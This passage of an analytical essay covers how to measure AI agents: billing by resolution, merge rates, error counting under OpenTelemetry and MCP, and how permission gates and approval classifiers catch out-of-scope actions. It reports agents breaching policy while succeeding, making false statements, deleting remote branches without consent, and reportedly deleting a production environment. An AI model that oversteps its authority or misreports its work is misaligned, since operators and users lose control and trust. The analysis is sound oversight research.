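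The vendor earns as much from an assumed resolution as from a confirmed one. At $0.99 each, the 6,600 resolutions in the example log would cost the shop $6,534, excluding the base fee. Silent customers account for $3,564 of that. If the audit is right, the shop pays about $891 for 900 conversations in which the customer left with the problem unsolved. A vendor paid this way earns more when unhappy customers leave quietly than when they ask for help, so it has less reason to make a human easy to reach. Intercom's deductions for reopened conversations and free escalations for frustrated customers reduce this incentive but don't remove it.

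Intercom has since begun charging for "outcomes", which include both resolutions and handovers that an operator has planned in advance. For example, Fin might collect the details of a damaged parcel and pass them to the warehouse team. A planned handover earns the same $0.99 as a resolution, so Intercom has less to gain from keeping that customer in the chat. But the number of outcomes on an invoice now includes problems that Fin handed over rather than solved.

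Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, so operators don't pay for every customer who goes silent. However, Zendesk uses its own model to verify resolutions, and it would earn more if the model were lenient. Nothing in its published rules suggests that the model is lenient, but operators can check this by reviewing a sample of verified conversations by hand.

### Merged code, accepted suggestions and judged sessions

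Most public evidence about the success of coding agents comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers can merge or refuse. A merge resembles a confirmation of success because someone responsible for the code accepted the change. Merges are also easy to count on GitHub, a site where many projects publish their code.

An accepted suggestion is a smaller event, in which a developer keeps code that the tool offers. Software can log this automatically, but the developer may delete the code a minute later. Fin's copied answer rate is a customer service equivalent. It measures how often staff copy an answer from Fin's assistant into their reply, whether or not they then rewrite it.

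A model can also read the record of a coding session and judge whether the agent did what the developer asked. This covers work that never becomes a pull request. The model's typical error is to approve code that looks right but fails when run.

Maintainers may merge an agent's work only after it has been revised. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were merged as first submitted.

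Success rates depend just as much on the sample. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 59.0% of those from Claude Code, compared with 83.8% in a different sample. The merge rate across all five agents was 71.5%, but this largely reflects OpenAI's Codex, which produced 65% of the pull requests and had a merge rate of 82.6%. The other four agents had a combined rate of 50.9%.

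Unfinished cases also affect the rate. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which also covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents, reports that 6.9% were still open when the researchers collected the data. Leaving these out would raise the merge rate from 71.5% to about 77%. The study also found that the median time to a decision was less than an hour for Codex pull requests and 13 hours for those by GitHub's Copilot. Codex's code may have been easier to approve, or the people who started the agent may have merged its work without much review.

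The kind of work also affects the rate. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to speed up software, so an agent that mostly edits documentation will look more successful. This doesn't explain all of Codex's lead, since *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Codex had the highest acceptance rate in most categories of work. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which draws on a different set of projects, found that Claude had the highest rate.

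*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of files that set up servers and networks, is the clearest example of this problem. It compares 199,343 human pull requests with 27,842 by "silent" agents, whose involvement nobody had disclosed. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the agents' requests and 78.9% of the human ones. Adjusting for size, tool and month reduced the agents' lead from 8.5 percentage points to 6.2. When the researchers also compared requests within the same project, the agents were 4.0 points behind, probably because people use silent agents more in projects that merge nearly everything.

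Maintainers also consider who submitted the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 659,501 pull requests from before coding agents, in which an author's earlier contact with the project and its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, in which merging was a poor indicator of code quality after the merge.

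A rejected pull request is ambiguous in the same way. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which most of the ag, ents' rejected pull requests were abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or failed builds or tests. A lack of response therefore lowers a coding agent's merge rate, although it raises Fin's resolution rate.

### Right result, broken rule

An agent can also produce the result that the user wanted while breaking a rule. For example, a refund agent might pay the correct amount without checking the customer's identity, and customer satisfaction and account balances would not reveal the missed check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success" and measures it on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues also used.

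They gave three models retail and airline tasks and ran each task four times. GPT-5 then judged every transcript with the shop's or airline's policy and the expected result in front of it. It checked whether the agent

- followed the policy,
- described the policy correctly,
- did what it claimed to have done,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's wishes, and
- answered every question.

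A run counted as a clean success only if it reached the right end state and passed all six checks.

| Model | Retail: right end state | Retail: also passed all checks | Airline: right end state | Airline: also passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of apparent successes failed at least one check. Mistral's model scored higher than Kimi's on retail tasks when only the end state counted, but lower when runs also had to pass the checks. The gap between the two counts grew when models had to succeed on repeated runs. GPT-5 reached the right end state in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so while passing every check on only 24%.

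"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these failures. In the airline cases the researchers examined by hand, actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's errors. Many of the rest were false statements about the policy or the data. These can still harm a customer who relies on them, but quoting a wrong fare in passing is different from issuing an unauthorised refund. The test treats both as equally disqualifying.

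The judge's accuracy is only partly known. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen assessments and agreed with 89% of them. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This second check shows how often the judge flagged a run wrongly, but not how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own transcripts. The researchers found faults in τ-bench itself, including tasks whose scoring rules contradicted each other.

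*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher share on τ²-bench, a related test. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, earned a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one breach of procedure. However, in 449 of the 723 breaches recorded across the wider set of runs, the agent broke a rule against sending text to the user and making a tool call in the same message, which a customer would hardly notice.

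An operator who applies such checks to live conversations therefore has to decide which violations cancel a success. Skipping an identity check before a refund clearly should, but a formatting slip probably shouldn't. The kettle conversation is less clear, because the agent paid the right amount only after the gate had blocked its first request. It would pass a check of the final payment but fail a check of every action.

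## Counting errors and deciding whose they are

When the policy search timed out in the kettle conversation, the agent got an error code instead of the policy text. That made the timeout a technical error, which monitoring software can count without anyone reading the trace.

Other errors produce no error code. In a silent error, every tool works but the agent does the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer. In an instruction error, the agent correctly follows a wrong instruction. Suppose the shop started refunding delivery charges last month but nobody updated the policy page. The agent would read the page correctly and refund $84, which is $10 too little. A customer can also cause an instruction error by typing the wrong order number.

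Ordinary monitoring tracks error codes, response times and request volume, so it detects little besides technical errors. An auditor who could catch a misdirected refund would probably still approve the $84 refund, because it matches the written policy. Only the customer or someone who knew about the change would object. The errors that are easiest to count are often the least serious, since a search that times out usually causes a delay of a few seconds, while a wrong refund costs somebody money.

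A technical error can also lead to a silent one. If both policy searches had failed and the agent had guessed the policy, the log would show two failed searches followed by a normal refund.

### How software records an error

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* defines an operation as failed if it throws an exception (a signal that the software couldn't continue normally) or returns an error in another way, such as an error code. The monitoring software should then set the span's status to "Error" and add a label, error.type, for the kind of error. If the operation ended without an error, the software leaves the status unset. A span with no error status can therefore mean either that the operation worked or that the software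 wasn't programmed to detect the failure.

Whether a code counts as an error also depends on what the agent was trying to do. OpenTelemetry gives the example of the web's "404 Not Found" code, which is an error if the application expected the page to exist but not if it was only checking whether it did. When a refund agent checks whether a discount code is real, "not found" is a useful answer, but the same response for an order the customer paid for yesterday means something has gone wrong. General-purpose monitoring software often can't distinguish these cases.

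OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* apply the same rules to language model calls. They require an error.type label only if the call ended in an error, and developers may define their own values for it. A separate field records why the model stopped generating text. If that field contains "length", the reply reached its maximum length and may break off mid-sentence, but the call can still count as error-free. The conventions require a conversation ID only when one is available. Without it, an operator can count failed calls but can't tell how many conversations they affected.

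These conventions aren't final. They were still in "Development" status in May, according to the software vendor Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry also advises that existing monitoring tools keep using the older version by default, so two operators who both follow OpenTelemetry may have logs in different formats.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) describes two ways to report a failure. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because the tool doesn't exist, or that the server failed. A tool execution error means that the tool received the request but couldn't carry it out, perhaps because a date was in the wrong format or a business rule forbade the action. In that case the tool returns an ordinary result marked "isError: true", with a message that the model can use to correct itself and try again.

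Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes a tool error as "a successful JSON-RPC result" (JSON-RPC is the message format that MCP uses). The error therefore counts as a success at the protocol level, and monitoring software that looks only for protocol errors will miss it. Developers have reported gaps of this kind. In November 2025, jboolean (2025) proposed a fix to one of Datadog's monitoring libraries because it hadn't marked some failed tool calls as errors. Another developer, strawgate, reported that FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP tools, didn't set the error.type label, although OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions call for it.

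The error count also depends heavily on how the tool's developer chooses to report a refusal. In the kettle conversation, the operator counted the timeout as an error and the refused $94 refund as a block. If the gate had returned its refusal as a tool execution error, on the grounds that a business rule forbade the refund, the same trace would contain two errors in five calls.

Developers have also moved failures from one category to the other. Model Context Protocol contributors proposed that a request with invalid arguments, such as a flight booking for a past date, should produce a tool execution error, which the model can read, instead of a protocol error. blackwell-systems (2026) proposed this change for one set of tools in May 2026. Three months earlier, kaigritun (2026) had proposed the opposite change for calls to tools that don't exist. Both changes bring the software into line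 with the standard. But if an operator counts only protocol errors, its error rate could change after an update even though the agent keeps making the same mistakes.

### What Datadog's error rates measure

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers model calls that customers recorded with the company's monitoring software. In February 2026, 5% of those calls had an error, and 60% of the errors were caused by rate limits, which are the limits that model providers set on a customer's use in a given period. In March, 2% of calls had an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors, or nearly 8.4 million.

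| Share of all model calls | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 5% | 2% |
| Rate-limit error | 3% | about 0.6% |
| Any other error | 2% | about 1.4% |

The overall error rate more than halved in a month, mostly because of a drop in rate-limit errors. When a provider rejects a call for exceeding a limit, the model never answers, so the error isn't evidence about its judgement. Datadog sorts the remaining errors into faults on the provider's servers, other rejected requests and a general category, none of which would show whether an agent refunded the right customer. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the agents made better decisions, and agents with an error rate of zero could still make poor decisions in every conversation.

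The rate partly reflects how operators build and run their agents. Datadog points out that agents working in long loops, or in groups, can send bursts of requests that use up the allowed capacity. Automatic retries then add to the load and can turn a brief shortage into a lasting failure. Two operators using the same model could therefore have very different rates if only one limits how many calls its agent can make.

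The 5% and 2% are also not typical rates for a company. Datadog's customers use cloud services more than companies in general, and the percentages pool all their calls, so a few heavy users could account for much of the total. The report's notes on method don't mention retries. If one customer's software records each failed attempt and another's records only the final outcome, the same ten failed attempts could add ten errors to Datadog's total from the first customer and none from the second.

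A Datadog press release from April 2026, which Scoop published as *As Companies Race To Scale, AI Is Straining Under Operational Limits* (2026), puts the failure rate at "around 5 per cent" in a sentence that gives no month. Datadog's figure for March was less than half that. The company sells tools for finding such failures, so it has a commercial interest in the higher number.

### Retries and recovered errors

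The example log has so far contained only 100 failed tool calls. Suppose instead that 5,000 of the agent's 100,000 calls failed that month, 3,000 of them because a tool had limited the rate of requests. Retries resolved all but 500 of the failures, which were spread over 300 conversations. An audit against the shop's current rules also found 90 wrong refunds that had raised no error code, each in a different conversation and none in those 300.

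| What counts as an error | Errors | Divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed call | 5,000 | 100,000 tool calls | 5% |
| A failed call, excluding rate limits | 2,000 | 100,000 tool calls | 2% |
| A failure that remained after retries | 500 | 100,000 tool calls | 0.5% |
| A conversation with a remaining failure | 300 | 9,000 answered conversations | 3.3% |
| A conversation with a remaining failure or a wrong refund | 390 | 9,000 answered conversations | 4.3% |

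The operator could publish either 5% or 0.5% as its rate of failed calls, depending on whether it counts errors that a retry fixed. The 5% is more useful to engineers, because every failed attempt slows the conversation and the retries might not work next month. The 0.5% is closer to what customers experience, but it doesn't show how many of them had a problem. The errors that retries didn't fix affected 3.3% of conversations, rather than the 5.4% expected if they had occurred independently, because some conversations had several.

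Adding the 90 wrong refunds to the remaining 500 errors would raise the rate per call only from 0.5% to 0.59%. Yet these refunds account for nearly a quarter of the affected conversations, and probably for most of the money lost.

Merging retries would also shrink the denominator. If 4,500 failed calls each succeeded on a single retry, it would fall to 95,500 actions. The rate of remaining failures would still round to 0.5%, so the denominator matters much less here than the decision about what counts as an error. Under MCP, software may also send a second request when nothing has failed, because a tool can reply that it needs more information and the software then resends the call under a new ID. An operator that counts both requests records two calls and no errors for one action, which makes the agent look slightly more reliable.

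OpenTelemetry recommends leaving a recovered error off the record of the operation that eventually succeeded. The policy search in the kettle conversation would then count as a success. But the monitoring software can also keep a separate span for each attempt, and the span for the first attempt would show the timeout. The operator therefore has to say which spans it counted.

An operator should also be strict about what it counts as a recovery. If a search fails and a second one returns the policy, the agent has recovered. If the agent instead answers from memory, the log may look just as smooth, but the agent never got the information it needed.

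### Timeouts, cancellations and partial completion

A timeout shows that no reply arrived in time, but the action may still have taken place. This makes little difference for a search. But if a request for an $84 refund times out, the payment system may already have sent the money, and a retry could send it again. The first request would then look like a failure even though it worked, and the retry would look like a success even though it cost the shop an extra $84. Only the payment records can show whether the first refund went through.

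Timeouts are also hard to compare across logs. A draft of the Model Context Protocol assigns no standard code to a timeout that arises inside the developer's own software rather than at the tool. Two operators may therefore label the same event differently, or only one of them may log it.

Cancellations are harder to classify because they may not involve a fault. If a customer closes the chat while the agent is looking up an order, some software throws an exception, which fits OpenTelemetry's general definition of a failed operation. The tool did not fail, so the operator can reasonably leave the call out of the error count. But if the customer left because the lookup had taken three minutes, leaving it out hides a problem. It is better to count cancellations separately and record how long the user had waited.

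A call can also succeed in part. Suppose the agent requests refunds for three items in one call, and the payment system refunds only two. If the system returns an error, the operator records a failure although most of the work is done, and an automatic retry might refund the same two items again. If it returns a success, the missing refund may go unnoticed. If 200 calls in the example log ended this way without an error code, the rate of remaining failures would be 0.5% or 0.7%, depending on whether the operator counts them as failures. Counting items instead of calls avoids the problem for refunds, but it doesn't help with work that has no natural parts, such as a half-written report.

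### Model, tool, configuration or user

After counting the errors, an operator usually wants to know what caused them. The usual candidates are the model, the tools, the configuration (such as permissions and instructions) and the user. A wrong refund might happen because

- the model misread a correct policy,
- the order system returned the wrong price,
- the shop left an outdated policy page in place, or
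- the customer gave someone else's order number.

Suppose a reviewer attributes 45 of the 90 wrong refunds to the model, 25 to the outdated page and 20 to customers. The operator could report that the agent made an error in 0.5% of answered conversations, or that 1% of them ended in a wrong refund. Although 0.5% is a fairer measure of the model, the 1% figure is more useful to a buyer, who will also have imperfect policy pages and careless customers.

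Many errors have more than one cause. An agent might choose the wrong customer because a search for "J. Smith" returned two, the agent picked the first, and the shop didn't require an identity check. A better search tool, a more careful model or a stricter rule could each have prevented the mistake. If the operator must name a single cause, it can choose whichever it prefers, and a vendor will tend to choose something other than its model. Allowing several causes per error avoids this, but the totals by cause will then add up to more than the number of errors.

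### Amazon's outages

A public dispute over an AWS outage was about this choice. In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's account of the story, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees said this was the second recent disruption to involve AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

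Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was briefly interrupted in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

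The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its post, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the outage but doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both that choice and the excessive permissions. Amazon is correct that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but that shows only that the permissions were dangerous, not that deleting the environment was a good decision. Neither account is easy to verify, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro.

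An operator that counts every outage in which an agent took part would include this one, but an operator that counts only those caused by an agent's error could follow Amazon's reasoning and report none. The count also depends on which parts of the company it covers. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. The total is one for AWS and, if the employees were right about the second event, two for Amazon as a whole.

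A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and attributed the outage to user error, which its systems had allowed to spread.

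The wiki case resembles the refund agent with the outdated policy page. The tool may have summarised its source accurately, and the engineer could have checked the advice, so Amazon's explanation is partly reasonable. But operators deploy such tools so that engineers don't have to check every source, and "unrelated" is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own account of the advice. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, links the outages directly to AI. Its AI-generated summary also lists AWS among the affected services, which Amazon denies. Counting AI incidents from such a database will give a higher number than counting them from Amazon's statements.

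### Whether reviewers agree

A failure taxonomy, which is a fixed list of error types with definitions, can make these decisions more consistent. One of the best known for agents is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which is based on 150 traces from systems in which several agents work together. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: problems in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

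The researchers tested whether different people would apply the labels in the same way, and reported agreement of 0.88 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the fact that two people will sometimes choose the same label by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two reviewers agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

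This is a high score, but the annotators had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions together. Reviewers given only the list might agree less. The traces also came from test tasks such as programming problems rather than from live customers.

Reviewers can agree on the type of failure and still disagree about whose fault it was. The taxonomy classifies an agent's failure to follow its task description as a system design problem, but an operator could just as well blame the model.

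An operator can measure this disagreement by having two people independently assign causes to the same errors. Suppose two reviewers choose the same main cause for 63 of the 90 wrong refunds, or 70%, when they would be expected to agree on 30% by chance. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, would be (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.57. The reviewers would have disagreed about 27 refunds, so the operator couldn't treat the 45 attributed to the model as a firm count.

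## Counting blocked actions and attempts to exceed authority

In the kettle conversation, the gate blocked the $94 refund and allowed the $84 one. Software can count these decisions automatically, so the number of blocked actions is easy to publish as evidence of safety. But a gate can block a harmless action or allow one the agent had no authority to take. The gate's log also omits the order lookup and the two policy searches, which never went through it.

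### Four counts from one gate

Suppose that in the example log, the refund agent sent 8,000 of its 100,000 tool calls to the gate, which blocked 240. An auditor reviews all 8,000 and finds that 40 of the 240 blocked actions exceeded the agent's authority, as did 10 of the 7,760 allowed actions.

| Count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the gate | 8,000 | 8% of tool calls |
| Actions blocked | 240 | 3% of gated actions |
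| Correct blocks | 40 | 17% of blocks |
| Out-of-scope actions that ran | 10 | 0.13% of allowed actions |

The agent made 50 out-of-scope attempts. The gate blocked 40 and the other 10 succeeded, so the catch rate was 80% and the miss rate was 20%. The gate's other 200 blocks stopped harmless actions. The agent attempted 7,950 harmless actions in all, so the false positive rate was 2.5%.

An operator who announced that the gate had "prevented 240 unauthorised actions" would overstate the number sixfold and leave out the 10 unauthorised actions that ran. Those 10 are different from the 90 wrong refunds found by the earlier audit, because an agent with authority to refund up to $100 can misread a price and refund too much without exceeding its authority.

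Checking the 240 blocks is manageable, but the 10 missed actions are hidden among 7,760 allowed ones. An operator who reviews only the blocks can tell how many were correct, but not what share of the attempts the gate caught.

Even the figure of 50 covers only gated actions. If the agent looked up a stranger's address through a tool that had no gate, that attempt isn't counted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a test of whether agents exceed their authority on harmless tasks, avoids this problem by requiring researchers to log every channel through which the agent could take a forbidden action. Few operators could do the same, since only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

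OpenAI has published unusually complete counts of reviewed and blocked actions for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Codex took 9,280 inside a sandbox that limited what it could change, so they needed no review. A second model reviewed the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

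OpenAI reports an approval rate of 99.1% for reviewed actions and an "effective" rate of 99.93% for all actions. The higher figure counts unreviewed actions as approved. Neither figure shows how many denials were correct or how many approved actions should have been denied, so a reader can't calculate a catch rate from them.

Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases for that. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help. It also caught 99.3% of the cases in which someone had planted instructions in material the agent read, but only for some categories of attack; across all categories, it caught 90.2%. OpenAI explains that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

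### Why the number of blocks rises

If the gate in the example log blocks about 360 actions the next month instead of 240, at least four changes could have caused the increase.

| What changed | Gated actions | Out-of-scope attempts | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original month) | 8,000 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| The agent became worse, or its work became riskier | 8,000 | 200 | 160 | about 200 |
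| The operator made the gate stricter | 8,000 | 50 | 45 | 315 |
| The agent did more of the same work | 12,000 | 75 | 60 | 300 |

If blocked actions increased only because the agent did more work, dividing them by gated actions shows this, because the block rate stays at 3%. Detecting a stricter gate requires an audit, which would find the same number of attempts to exceed authority but many more actions blocked by mistake.

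The same count can result from a worse agent or from riskier work. A new model might be more likely to exceed its limits on ordinary orders, or the shop might have started to accept returns of gift sets, which have complicated refund limits. To tell which happened, the operator has to compare the counts for the same kind of request in both months.

Gates also change between software releases. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's approval classifier used to block every direct push to a project's default branch, which uploads changes straight to the main version of the code. The classifier began to allow routine direct pushes to that branch in version 2.1.203, and since version 2.1.211 it has allowed pushes to almost any branch of the project. Other releases added rules, such as one against merging a pull request that no person has approved. An operator who updated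 Claude Code could therefore see the number of blocked actions rise or fall even if the agent's behavior had not changed.

Repeated attempts inflate the count too. If the refund agent had asked for $94 three times before it tried $84, the log would contain three blocks for one misunderstanding. The total therefore also depends on how many blocks a system allows before it intervenes. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In March 2026, it ended unattended sessions at that point because nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, Claude keeps working while the blocked action stays blocked, so one unattended session can now accumulate more blocks.

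### What counts as out of scope

An agent's authority can come from four places.

- A technical permission is a setting that software enforces. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks an action before the classifier sees it, and the user can't override the rule by asking.
- A written policy is text that the agent or the gate has to interpret, such as a page stating that the agent may not refund delivery charges.
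- The user's words can widen or narrow the agent's authority during a session, for example "don't deploy until I've checked it".
- An inference from the user's words covers what nobody stated. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test probably doesn't want it to delete the test.

Whether a user's request authorises an action depends on who the user is. A developer can usually authorise changes to their own project, but a shop's customer can't authorise a refund by requesting it.

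Violations of technical permissions are the easiest to count, but an operator who counted only these would miss violations of most of its own written rules, because permissions cover only a small part of what operators forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a built-in control, and a human check indicated that the true share is well below that. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on the content of a file, and no permission setting inspects content.

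When limits are unstated, the number of attempts to exceed them depends partly on how people write their requests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code never went out of scope on a set of scenarios when the prompt stated what the user had consented to. Removing that statement raised the out-of-scope rate to 17.1%. The researchers consider the version without it the better test because users rarely list what is off-limits. Two operators using the same model could have very different counts if only one trains its staff to write precise instructions.

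A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Developers keep some branches on their own computers and share others through a remote server. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

A reviewer could reasonably call this out of scope because the user hadn't mentioned remote branches, colleagues might still need them, and the deletion was irreversible. Anthropic takes this view, and its current rule in *Configure auto mode* requires the user to name both the destructive operation and its target. Another reviewer could also reasonably call the deletion authorised, since remote branches are branches, deleting them is an ordinary way to clean up, and the team might do it every month.

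If the gate blocks the deletion, the first reviewer records an out-of-scope attempt and a correct block, while the second records a false positive and no attempt. Suppose a second auditor of the example log is similarly lenient and accepts as authorised 10 of the 40 correctly blocked actions and 5 of the 10 missed ones. The number of attempts falls from 50 to 35 and the catch rate rises from 80% to 86%, although the gate made the same decisions.

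The user might also reply, "Yes, I meant the remote ones too." The operator then needs a rule for whether later consent removes the attempt from the count. Judging by what the user had said when the agent acted is better, because otherwise an agent that guesses correctly appears to have stayed within its authority.

The same command can be in scope for one user and out of scope for another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests gates by presenting each operation in four authorisation contexts, which a gate that checks only the command could not tell apart.

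A command can also do more than the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a database update that a user requested and Claude Code's classifier allowed, but that also deleted three tables. A separate approval system that examined the update's effects blocked it. The command was within the agent's authority but its effects were not, so an operator has to decide whether to judge authority by commands or by their results, which are harder to check before an action runs.

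### Anthropic's approval classifier

Claude Code traditionally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the classifier doesn't review the use of tools that only read or search, edits to files inside the project, or actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. It reviews most other actions, including commands to the operating system, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Its block rate is therefore the share blocked among a riskier subset of actions, and isn't comparable with the rate for a gate that checks every edit.

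The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Because the second stage sees only flagged actions, it can release an action but can't catch one that the first stage let through. Adding it can therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses, as Anthropic's results show.

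| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real out-of-scope actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees. If all of them were harmless, the second stage reduced the wrong blocks from 850 to 40, which would spare users many interruptions. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the calls were harmless, or say whether the sample includes calls that skip the classifier. If the sample includes them, the false positive rate among calls the classifier reviewed is higher than 0.4%.

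The 52 out-of-scope actions also came from employees' real sessions. Anthropic included an action if the employee denied it at the time or if it was flagged afterwards. The set is small because it contains only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that Anthropic captured and labelled. A 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, which suggests that Anthropic averaged over several runs.

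This way of collecting cases leaves out every attempt that nobody noticed. If those were subtler than the ones in the set, the classifier would probably miss more of them, and the 17% miss rate would be too low. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases, which tends to make a classifier look better than it would on new ones. The company doesn't say how many sessions the 52 cases came from, so nobody can use them to estimate how often Claude exceeds its authority.

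In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic considers the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

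Other test sets give very different miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode as a whole on 253 actions in tasks that deliberately left the user's authority ambiguous, and reported a miss rate of 81.0%. More than a third of those actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did review, the miss rate was about 70%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to real use. The 81.0% and 70% need the same caution, because few ordinary requests are designed to be ambiguous. A miss rate means little without a description of the test cases, and these figures also come from different versions of the classifier.

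### People as gates

The same four counts apply when a person decides whether to allow an action, but vendors usually publish only how often people approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users approve by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, have identified this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of human review.

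A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The gate in the example log also approved 97% of actions. A reviewer who made no mistakes would have approved 7,950 of the 8,000 actions, or 99.4%, because almost all were harmless.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and those who dislike prompts can turn them off. Claude Code starts with permission checks bypassed in 25% of interactive sessions. The remaining prompts may therefore go to different users and concern different commands than those in March.

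Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic plausibly suggests that people examine plans more closely. But the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so many of these rejections may be requests for a different design. If so, they are a poor measure of how well people spot danger.

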